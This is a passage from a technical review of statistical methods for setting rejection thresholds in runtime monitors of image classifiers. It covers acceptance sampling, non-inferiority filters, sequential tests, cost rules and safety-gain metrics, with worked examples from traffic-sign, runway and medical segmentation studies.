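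For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an uncertainty of at most 0.72%, or about one wrong answer in 139. The older wrapper, which evaluated each image separately, had a lowest guaranteed uncertainty more than twice as high and could give it for only about half as many cases. The new guarantee may be too strong, because the calibration data came from only 392 physical signs, each shown under 28 simulated conditions, and the paper mentions no correction for similar images. Even with no errors, 392 independent cases would support a limit of only 1.7% at that confidence. The 28 versions of each sign add some information, so the appropriate limit probably lies between 0.72% and 1.7%.

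The researchers also compared their wrapper with three simple rules for combining the uncertainties of successive images. One rule multiplies them, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Under this rule, two images with an uncertainty of 10% each have a combined uncertainty of 1%, and ten such images have a combined uncertainty of one in ten billion. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Overconfidence is the part of the error that comes from underestimating the risk.

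| Combined uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the values gave almost as good a Brier score as taking the lowest one, but it was about 30 times as overconfident. The voting results show that the errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, a vote over ten images with an average error rate of 7.89% would have been wrong at most about 0.05% of the time. The actual rate was 3.69%, nearly 70 times as high. Dirt on a lens or a sign affects every image in the series, so the classifier tends to repeat its mistake.

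Mishra and colleagues' 2026 recogniser also groups answers by sign, using the last five. It locks a label once at least three of the five agree with sufficient confidence, and then changes it only if a different label reaches three with clearly higher confidence. Voting and locking together raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33% on the city video, but voting alone added only 0.4 percentage points. One reason may be that the accuracy figure also counts signs the detector never found, which voting cannot correct. Their method makes the label more stable but, unlike the wrapper, does not estimate how likely the label is to be wrong.

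A stable label can also be consistently wrong. On a video with unfamiliar signs, the recogniser was only 37% accurate, mainly because it misclassified signs with high confidence. At high speed, a few signs also left the picture before the system had enough results to lock a label.

All these methods depend on the tracker to group images of the same sign. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that fills gaps when the detector misses a sign in some frames. This recovers real signs, but it can also turn brief noise into a sign that isn't there. A sign's size and position in the picture change faster as the car approaches, so it is harder to match images across skipped frames.

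Other systems decide how much to rely on each image as it arrives. The system in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) maintains probabilities for the possible states of its surroundings and ignores the network's output for any image whose uncertainty is above a threshold. It therefore doesn't discard good images because of a few bad ones around them, but it needs a reliable uncertainty estimate for every image.

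A system that groups images by sign still needs a monitor for distribution shift. Groß and colleagues left out the part of the wrapper that checks whether the car is in conditions the classifier was built for, and assumed that all their data came from such conditions. Farhad and colleagues proposed SCUE's continuous score partly to do this check in an uncertainty wrapper. The score could come from a window covering many signs, while the answer for each sign would depend on that sign's own images.

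## Choosing a threshold that limits one of the two errors

Developers who group images by sign still have to decide how much uncertainty should cause the monitor to reject a batch. Factory inspectors face a similar decision when they test part of a delivery to accept or refuse the whole. Their methods can keep the probability of either refusing a good delivery or accepting a bad one below a stated limit, and with enough data they can limit both. A monitor without labels can use these methods only with extra assumptions.

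### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

The most common inspection scheme is the (n, c) plan, which NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes. The inspector tests n random items from a lot and rejects the lot if more than c are defective. The plan's designers pick a low defect level at which lots should nearly always pass and a higher one at which they should nearly always fail. Producer's risk, which corresponds to the false rejection rate, is the probability of rejecting a lot at the lower level. Consumer's risk, which corresponds to the miss rate, is the probability of accepting a lot at the higher level. NIST gives typical values between 1% and 20% for each risk.

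Suppose an engineer has the true labels for a batch of 50 sign images and rejects the batch if it contains more than 5 errors. With a tolerated error t of 10%, this rule never misjudges the batch itself. It can still misjudge the driving conditions that produced the batch, which correspond to the factory's lot, because the number of errors varies by chance. If the errors are independent, the probability of accepting the batch follows from the binomial formula in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*:

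P(accept) = sum over d from 0 to 5 of [50! ÷ (d! × (50 − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(50 − d)

Here d is the number of errors in the batch and p is the long-run error rate in those conditions. The formula gives these results:

| Long-run error rate | Batches accepted | Batches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 79% | 21% |
| 10% | 62% | 38% |
| 15% | 22% | 78% |
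| 20% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the acceptance probability against the error rate. It starts near 100%, stays almost flat up to an error rate of about 3%, falls fastest near 10%, and levels off close to zero above 20%. A perfect inspection's curve would drop vertically at an error rate of 10%.

Lowering c moves the curve to the left, so the plan accepts fewer bad lots but also rejects more good ones. NIST's example plan tests 52 items and allows up to three defects. It accepts 22% of lots with 10% defects, compared with 62% for the plan above, but it also accepts only 74% of lots with 5% defects, compared with 96%.

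A larger sample makes the curve steeper. The plan with 50 images keeps both risks below 5% when the two levels are 5% and 20%. The engineer would need about 300 images and a limit of 21 errors to do the same for levels of 5% and 10%.

An uncertainty score estimates the errors instead of counting them, which flattens the curve. Suppose the score equals the batch's true inaccuracy plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the monitor rejects any batch that scores above 0.10. In conditions with a 5% error rate, the monitor rejects about 32% of batches, compared with 3.8% for the engineer with labels. In conditions with a 20% error rate, it accepts about 19%, compared with 4.8% for the engineer.

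Changing the rejection threshold τ moves this flatter curve sideways without making it steeper. If τ were raised to about 0.24, the monitor would again reject only 3.8% of batches with a 5% error rate, but it would accept more than 60% of batches with a 20% error rate.

Larger batches may reduce random error in the score, but they do not reduce systematic error. For example, a larger sample would not have helped Dario and colleagues' runway monitor detect frosted blur.

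### The presumption decides which mistake has a limit

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only when the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The significance level α limits the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, but not the probability of keeping a false one.

In acceptance sampling, the null hypothesis is usually that the lot's quality is acceptable. *Variables Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on plans that use measurements instead of counts, equates accepting a lot with failing to reject this hypothesis. In tests for distribution shift, the null hypothesis is similarly that the distribution has not changed. SafeML, for example, tests this hypothesis with an α of 5%.

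A monitor that rejected batches based on one such test would reject at most 5% of unshifted batches. The test would not limit the miss rate, because a batch passes unless the test detects a shift, and it may not detect one if the shift is subtle or the batch is small. The 5% limit also doesn't cover false rejections of batches that have shifted but are still accurate.

The opposite presumption is that the classifier is too inaccurate until the data show otherwise. The table compares the two presumptions for an engineer with 50 labelled images, a tolerated error of 10% and an α of 5%. It also includes the earlier plan for reference.

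| Presumption about the long-run error rate | Batch rejected if it has | Rejected at a 5% error rate | Rejected at a 10% error rate | Accepted at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 10 or more errors | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 44% |
| None (earlier plan) | 6 or more errors | 3.8% | 38% | 4.8% |
| At least 10% | 2 or more errors | 72% | 97% | 0.02% |

If the engineer presumes that the conditions are acceptable, they reject a batch only if it has at least ten errors, and they accept 44% of batches from conditions with twice the tolerated error rate. If the engineer presumes that the conditions are unacceptable, they accept a batch only if it has at most one error. Two errors in 50 is only 4%, but conditions with an error rate of exactly 10% would produce two or fewer errors in about 11% of batches, so two errors aren't enough evidence to rule out that rate. With this stricter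 rule, the engineer also rejects 72% of batches from conditions with half the tolerated error rate.

### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, built a test that presumes the classifier is too inaccurate and needs no labels for the new data. They had in mind a company that has trained a classifier and a customer who wants to know whether it will work on the customer's own images. The method has four steps:

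1. For each image in a labelled set kept apart from training, the developers calculate 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two leading classes.
2. They fit a logistic regression, a formula that converts the signals into the probability that the classifier's answer is right.
3. They average this probability over a labelled test set and over the new, unlabelled images. Each average is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy.
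4. They compare the two averages with a non-inferiority test.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin, m. Here the null hypothesis is that the estimated accuracy on the new data is more than m below the estimated accuracy on the test set. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise it returns "inconclusive". A car would have to treat "inconclusive" as a rejection of the batch.

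Suppose the classifier is 97% accurate on a large test set and the tolerated error is 10%, so m is seven percentage points. A batch of 50 images has an average estimated probability of 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The estimated accuracy has dropped five points, which is within the margin. The filter still returns "inconclusive", because an average this high would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the true drop were seven points. With 500 images and the same average, that probability would be below 0.1%, and the filter would return "suitable".

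If the filter's assumptions hold, it returns "suitable" with probability at most α when accuracy has fallen by more than m. Pouget and colleagues call this error a false positive, but for a batch monitor it is a missed inaccurate batch.

The filter was tested on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data. One contains satellite images from different years and regions, another microscope images of cells from different experiments, and the third online comments that mention different groups of people. The tests used an α of 5% and an m of zero, so any loss of accuracy made a dataset unsuitable.

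| New data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable datasets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments as training | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments | 93.3% | 0.2% |

All five averages in the last column are below the 5% limit. But they come from three training runs of each classifier, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, reaching 6.0% for satellite images from the same years and 11.9% for cell images from new experiments.

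Nearly 29,000 of the experiments use the satellite images. In about 8,400 of these, accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of those cases. But the experiments reuse 46 groups of images in many combinations, so they provide much less evidence than 8,400 independent tests would.

The filter presumes that data is unsuitable, so, as expected, it was less reliable at recognising suitable data. Among the satellite images from later years, unsuitable datasets outnumbered suitable ones by nearly three to one. This ratio and the published error rates imply that the filter returned "inconclusive" for roughly a quarter of the suitable datasets.

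A batch monitor would have far less data than the groups of satellite images, which each contained at least 666 images and many of which contained several thousand. With batches of 50 images, the chance error of the average would be at least 3.6 times as large, so the monitor would return "inconclusive" much more often.

### What the filter's limit depends on

The 5% limit holds only if the estimated probabilities are right on average for the new data as well as for the test data. If they are not, the developers have to correct the margin:

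corrected margin = m + overestimate of accuracy on the test data − overestimate of accuracy on the new data

For example, if the filter overestimates accuracy on foggy images by four points and is exactly right on the test set, a margin of seven points has to shrink to three. (One definition in the paper gives these errors the opposite sign, so a developer who followed it would widen the margin instead of narrowing it.) Pouget and colleagues prove that the limit holds with this correction. They also state that there is no guarantee without knowledge of the two errors, and that good calibration on arbitrary new data is impossible in practice.

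The limit can fail badly, as one of their comparisons shows. They rebuilt the filter several times with only one signal each and tested it on the satellite images from later years, with α still at 5%. The filter accepted 0.8% of the unsuitable datasets when it used energy, a signal that combines all of the classifier's raw outputs, but 81% when it used the standard deviation of those outputs. Both versions used the same test, but the standard deviation gave poorly calibrated probabilities even on familiar data.

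None of the experiments in the table above used the corrected margin, because Pouget and colleagues considered the necessary labels hard to obtain. On the satellite images, the filter often overestimated accuracy on new data, and the overestimate grew as the classifier got worse. True accuracy fell faster than the overestimate grew, so the filter could still detect large drops, and its wrong decisions were mostly on datasets close to the acceptance limit. But in a separate trial with a margin of five points, poor calibration raised the share of unsuitable datasets that the filter accepted.

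The proof also assumes that the averages are normally distributed and that the images are independent, but consecutive frames of the same sign are not independent. The method covers only cases where the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. It does not cover changes in how common each class is.

Pouget and colleagues exclude safety-critical uses, such as reading stop signs, that require good performance on each individual input or in the worst case.

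Pouget and colleagues address the calibration problem with a periodic audit, in which the developers label a small sample of the new data, measure how far the filter overestimates accuracy, and correct the margin. A small sample may not be enough, however. At an accuracy of about 95%, an audit of 50 images could leave the overestimate uncertain by up to six points in either direction, nearly as much as the seven-point margin in the example. Reducing this uncertainty to two points could take about 450 labelled images. Pouget and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample may not represent the data met in deployment. For example, images from clear days would not show how far the filter overestimates accuracy in fog.

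### Thresholds calibrated on labelled data

Developers with enough labelled batches can test candidate thresholds directly. One framework for this is Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises how it uses labelled calibration data to find thresholds that keep a chosen risk below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a batch monitor, developers could choose the miss rate as the risk.

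Suppose the developers want 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, and they have 100 independent inaccurate batches. For each candidate value of τ, they test the null hypothesis that the monitor misses more than 10% of such batches, and they can reject it only if the monitor misses at most four of the 100. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would miss four or fewer only 2.4% of the time, but it would miss five or fewer 5.8% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. A threshold at which the monitor missed eight batches would therefore fail the test, even though the observed miss rate is only 8%.

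If the developers tried many thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, it may have passed by luck. They can avoid this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the lowest τ, and stopping at the first failure.

Selective-risk bounds use similar reasoning to limit the share of errors among accepted inputs, which is a different quantity from the miss rate.

All of these guarantees assume that operational data always come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Timans and colleagues point out that developers calculate the threshold once and then use it indefinitely. A threshold that met the error limit on foggy images is not guaranteed to meet it on blurred ones.

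*Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* (Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, 2026) applied this kind of calibration to programs that outline organs or tumours in scans. A doctor reviews an outline if the program's certainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the outline stands. The researchers measured quality with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. They set a minimum score, such as 0.7, which has the same role as the tolerated error. They then looked for the threshold that let through as many good outlines as possible while poor ones made up at most 5% of cases.

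In their example with abdominal scans, they were 95% confident that at least 27% of cases would get a good outline with no review. They say the method guarantees that fewer than 5% of the automated outlines are poor, but their formula divides the number of poor outlines by all cases, including those that go to a doctor. If 27% of all cases get a good automated outline and 5% get a poor one, about 16% of the automated outlines are poor.

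Rimez and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence limit for the share of good automated outlines but not for the share of poor ones. They chose the threshold so that poor outlines in the calibration sample just met the 5% limit, so the true share could easily be somewhat higher. A stated limit can still show that a program isn't ready. With a limit of 3%, most of the versions they tested on pancreas scans could not be relied on to produce more good outlines than the number of poor ones the limit allowed.

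Another common way to choose a threshold is to maximize the F1 score, which limits neither mistake. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studied programs that trace blood vessels in images of the retina and refer uncertain pixels to a person. One of the referral rules used the single threshold with the highest F1 score on labelled validation images. The F1 score combines precision, here the share of referred pixels that were wrong, with recall, the share of wrong pixels that were referred. A threshold with 50% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, as does one with 90% precision and 50% recall, but the first misses 10% of the wrong pixels and the second misses 50%.

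### Testing batch after batch

Even if a threshold limits the error rate per decision, mistakes accumulate over a journey. A monitor with four-second batches makes 900 decisions an hour. If it falsely rejects 5% of acceptable batches, it will make about 45 false rejections in an hour of driving with no inaccurate batches. If the batches are independent, the probability of at least one false rejection is 64% after 20 batches.

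The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the decisions. To keep the probability of any false rejection in an hour below 5%, the probability of a false rejection in each decision can be at most 5% ÷ 900, or 0.0056%. In the engineer's plan with 50 labelled images and a long-run error rate of 5%, this would raise c from 5 to 10. The share of batches accepted when the error rate is 20% would then rise from 4.8% to 58%.

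If the test presumes that the classifier is too inaccurate, misses accumulate over repeated tests instead. In a long stretch of fog, a filter with an α of 5% could have up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 independent inaccurate batches. The same problem arises if a user keeps adding images and repeating the test until it returns "suitable". For that case, Pouget and colleagues suggest the O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock methods, which adjust the significance level for testing the same hypothesis at several stages of data collection.

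Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that batch tests are poorly suited to data that arrive continuously, because developers must fix the batch size in advance without knowing how much data it will take to detect a given shift. A sequential test instead updates its evidence with each observation and can stop at any time.

Timans and colleagues use a sequential test that works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within its limit. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each image, someone supplies the true label, and the wealth changes by this factor:

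1 + λ × (z − t)

Here z is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, t is the tolerated error, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier images. If t is 10% and λ is 2, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets are fair. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on, so a monitor that raises an alarm at that level has at most a 5% probability of ever raising a false alarm.

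The time to a correct alarm depends on how far the error rate exceeds the limit. At an error rate of 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 images on average. At 12%, it takes about 1,400 images even with the best choice of λ.

Earlier good performance can delay the alarm. With λ fixed at 2, a run of 100 images with five errors reduces the wealth to about one ten-millionth. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm comes after about 125 images instead of 20. Timans and colleagues reduce this effect by betting nothing while the average error is below the limit. They also suggest using only a sliding window of recent images, which reacts faster but makes false alarms more likely.

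In a trial on photographs with a growing share of unfamiliar images, the betting method stayed within its limit on false alarms, but an alarm based on the plain average of past errors did not. The betting method was slower to detect real violations.

This guarantee is again based on the presumption that the classifier is good enough, so it limits false alarms but not misses. Timans and colleagues show that a sequential test can start from the opposite presumption if the data distribution never changes. A threshold that the test has found safe then remains safe. If the distribution can shift, a safe threshold may become unsafe, and they offer no such guarantee.

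The betting method also needs a label for every image it uses. Amoukou and colleagues replaced the labels with a second model that predicts which inputs the main model will get badly wrong. They raise an alarm when the share of inputs flagged by the second model is clearly higher than it was on labelled data from before deployment. The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of inputs the second model flags by mistake does not rise in operation. A harmless change that makes inputs look difficult, such as a new camera with slightly noisier images, could raise that share.

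The method was tested on US census data, using a separate model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on its state's data for 2014 and then made predictions for other states and later years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that guarantees for monitors without labels rest on assumptions that are hard to check. Their own method uses a few true labels along with many unlabelled images. A second model labels all the images, and the true labels correct its mistakes:

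estimated error rate = error rate on the unlabelled images according to the second model + true error rate on the labelled images − error rate on the labelled images according to the second model

For example, suppose that the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled images and 10% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 15%. The estimate is then 12 + 15 − 10 = 17%. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided that the labelled images come from the same conditions as the unlabelled ones. A better second model makes it more precise. (The full method also adjusts how much weight the second model's labels get.)

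Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a safety system. The classifier's average error since the start passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

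A delay of 160 steps is 2,560 images, or more than 100 seconds at 25 images per second. Of those images, 160 would need true labels. The method would therefore suit a manufacturer that already labels stored frames and wants to know whether a classifier is getting worse across a fleet.

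## Weighing false rejections against missed batches

A developer who has capped the miss rate still has to decide how many false rejections to accept to meet that cap. The developer can use decision theory to make this choice, by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake and choosing the action with the lower expected loss.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a batch is inaccurate, given everything the monitor has measured. C_false is the cost of a false rejection, and C_miss is the cost of a missed batch. Rejecting the batch is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Accepting it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The monitor should therefore reject when

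p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the monitor should reject a batch when the probability that it is inaccurate exceeds 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false rejection, the limit drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.01, and the monitor should reject even a batch that is 98% likely to be acceptable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although it is probably legitimate.

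Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset on German bank loans sets the cost of refusing a bad customer at 0 and the cost of refusing a good one at 1, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same cash. It is easy to make the same mistake with a monitor. Suppose that accepting an inaccurate batch costs 20 units and that the fallback is hard braking, which costs 10 units whether or not the batch was inaccurate. A false rejection then costs 10 units more than accepting the batch. A miss also costs only 10 units more than the right decision, which was to brake. The limit is therefore 0.5. A developer who entered 10 and 20 into the formula would get 0.33, and the car would brake too often.

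### A probability is different from a share of errors

Farhad and colleagues set the rejection threshold τ to 0.5 in their SCUE experiment. Treating a false rejection and a missed batch as equally bad also gives 0.5, but the match is a coincidence, because that threshold applies to the probability that a batch is inaccurate, while SCUE's score is an estimated share of errors. If t is 10%, a batch with a score of 0.3 is almost certainly inaccurate unless the score is very rough, yet a threshold of 0.5 would accept it.

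A developer can convert one into the other by measuring how widely true inaccuracies scatter around the score. If they follow a normal distribution centred on the score, with standard deviation σ, the cost rule becomes

τ = t − z × σ

Here z is 0 if a miss and a false rejection are weighted equally, 1.28 if a miss is weighted nine times as heavily, and 2.33 if it is weighted 99 times as heavily. With a t of 10% and a σ of 0.02, the three thresholds are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. With a σ of 0.10, both unequal weightings give a threshold below zero, so the monitor should reject every batch because the score is too imprecise to justify accepting any.

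The scatter may not be normal, and the score may be biased. For classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. A developer could sort labelled batches by score and set τ where the share of inaccurate batches first exceeds the cost rule's limit.

In the SCUE experiment with t at 40%, lowering the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator's τ from 0.5 to 0.4 is worthwhile if a miss is at least two-thirds as harmful as a false rejection. With t at 50%, the same change prevents at most one miss, so a miss would have to be at least 127 times as harmful as a false rejection to justify it.

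### When inaccurate batches are rare

If 1% of batches are inaccurate, 10,000 batches include 100 inaccurate ones. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false rejection rate catches 95 of these and misses 5. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 acceptable batches, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 rejections are correct, or about one in six.

With a batch every four seconds, an hour of driving produces eight or nine correct rejections and about 45 false ones. If the car stayed in its fallback for 30 seconds after every rejection, false rejections alone could take up 22 minutes of each hour. For half of its rejections to be correct, the monitor would need a false rejection rate below 1%.

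Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the frequency of inaccurate batches and the seriousness of each kind of mistake affect the best threshold only through one ratio, which is the share of inaccurate batches times C_miss, divided by the share of acceptable batches times C_false. If inaccurate batches become ten times rarer, the best threshold therefore moves about as far as it would if C_miss fell to a tenth of its value.

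A probability learned from a calibration set with many inaccurate batches will be far too high on an ordinary drive. Elkan proves a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds on the road = odds from calibration × (odds of an inaccurate batch on the road ÷ odds in the calibration set)

Suppose half of the calibration batches were inaccurate, and the monitor gives a new batch a 90% probability of being inaccurate, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of batches on the road are inaccurate, the corrected odds are 9 × (1 ÷ 99), or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%. If a false rejection is as bad as a missed inaccurate batch, the monitor should accept this one. The correction assumes that inaccurate batches on the road are rarer than those in the calibration set but otherwise similar, which is doubtful if the calibration set contained only artificial fog.

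### How drivers respond to false alarms

Designers of alarm systems usually set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces to this "fail-safe approach". People who experience frequent false alarms tend to trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

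The evidence from driving is mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, several simulator studies found that drivers complied less with collision warnings that were prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In one of the paper's own experiments, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. One earlier study found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

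Many drivers switch assistance off. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that 46% of car owners with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time, based on a January 2025 survey of 1,561 car owners. Most of those who switched it off said they felt they didn't need it, though Thatcham Research's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that inaccurate speed limits are "exactly why" people do this. Annoyance was a more common reason for disabling lane-keeping assistance than speed assistance. Half of those who switched lane-keeping off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

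These complaints are about wrong readings and unwanted steering, and a display that goes blank for four seconds may annoy drivers less. But if the fallback is an alert that the driver has to act on, lost trust can cancel the benefit of a low miss rate. If drivers acted on only half of the alerts from the monitor above, it would protect them from about 47 of the 100 inaccurate batches. A more lenient monitor that misses 20 of the 100 but rarely raises a false alarm would protect them from 72 if they acted on 90% of its alerts.

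### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. They give each possible future a safety score and a mission score, and average these scores over the situations the system may meet. In the simplest version for a classifier, the safety score is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong answer, the mission score is 0 when it rejects a right answer, and each score is 1 otherwise. The table applies this version to the 10,000 batches above.

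| Measure | General definition | Simple version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Safety with the monitor minus safety without it | Correct rejections ÷ all batches | 0.0095 |
| Residual hazard | Safety with perfect perception minus safety with the monitor | Missed batches ÷ all batches | 0.0005 |
| Availability cost | Mission score without the monitor minus mission score with it | False rejections ÷ all batches | 0.0495 |

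Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, which is 0.01 here. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are all measured as shares of all batches, so an availability cost of 0.05 can correspond to a low or a high false rejection rate, depending on how many batches were acceptable.

Under the cost rule, the average cost of mistakes per batch is C_miss × residual hazard + C_false × availability cost. A monitor is better than none if C_miss ÷ C_false is greater than availability cost ÷ safety gain. In the example, availability cost ÷ safety gain is 0.0495 ÷ 0.0095, or about 5.2. If C_miss is less than 5.2 times C_false, accepting every batch is better than using the monitor.

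### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures in 2026 to evaluate three monitors for their runway detector on 2,212 uncorrupted images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude matched the landing approach the network was built for. The second was the image-property monitor that had missed frosted blur. The third, an out-of-model-scope monitor, compared the network's internal values with the values it produced when it answered correctly in training.

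| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong and nearly 40% of those it got right, so only about one rejection in four was correct. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

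The three monitors rejected 41% of all images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097, only slightly more than the gain of about 0.082 from rejecting 41% at random. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%, down from 20.2%. The internal-values monitor did better relative to chance, with nearly twice the safety gain of random rejection at the same rate.

Some of the loss of availability is debatable. An engineer might want to reject an image taken outside the intended approach even if the network found the runway, but the measure counts this as a false rejection. The researchers also defined errors strictly, counting a predicted outline as wrong unless the area it shared with the true one was at least 70% of the total area covered by the two.

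The best option depends on the penalty assigned to a miss. The next table, calculated from the published figures, gives the average penalty per image if a false rejection has a penalty of 1 unit.

| Option | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 3 | Miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Internal-values monitor | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| All three monitors | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.36 |
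| Reject every image | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a miss is no worse than a false rejection, the best option is to have no monitor. If a miss is three times as bad, the best option is the internal-values monitor. If it is ten times as bad, the best option is to land without the runway detector, because the system should then reject any image with more than a 9% chance of an error, and the images that passed all three monitors were wrong about twice as often as that. Using all three monitors is the best of these four options only if a miss is between about 4.3 and 4.6 times as bad as a false rejection.

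### The definition of harm can reverse the verdict

In the simple version, every wrong answer does equal harm. Guerin and colleagues ran three experiments to see what happens when that assumption changes.

They first compared two monitors on small photographs with altered brightness, one using features from the classifier and the other using features from a separate network trained to reproduce its input. When harm meant a wrong answer, the second monitor had a higher safety gain (0.184 compared with 0.074) but about twice the availability cost (0.304 compared with 0.154). It was better only if a miss was at least 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection. When harm meant any brightness-altered image, whether or not the classifier got it wrong, the second monitor had a much higher safety gain because it was better at detecting those images.

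In a driving simulator, they then tested an emergency braking system that had to stop for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly. Over 53 runs with various image faults, it did well as an error detector, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. It did poorly when judged by accidents. About 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without it, and it prevented half of these, but it reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%. Each run ended as soon as the car braked, so one false alarm eliminated all the remaining frames. A real car would lose less driving time because it could drive on after a false alarm.

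In the remaining experiment, a drone has lost its position and must land in a city. A network proposes landing zones free of roads and buildings, and the monitor re-examines each zone at full resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor caught 80.5% of the dangerous zones, but it removed only about a third of the hazard at the place where the drone finally came down (a gain of 0.108, with 0.212 remaining). On some images the safety gain was negative because the monitor had rejected the only safe zone.

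A false rejection of a landing zone can therefore injure people, and so can needless emergency braking on a motorway. In such cases C_false is large, so the limit on p rises.

C_miss is the harm that a rejection would have prevented, so it is lower when the fallback comes too late. If a batch takes so long to fill that the car has already passed the junction, rejecting it prevents no harm. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for simulated robots, makes this point by evaluating each monitor together with the action it triggers. An alarm is useful only if an effective action is still possible and is worth taking, given how common failures are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

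### Budgets in place of costs

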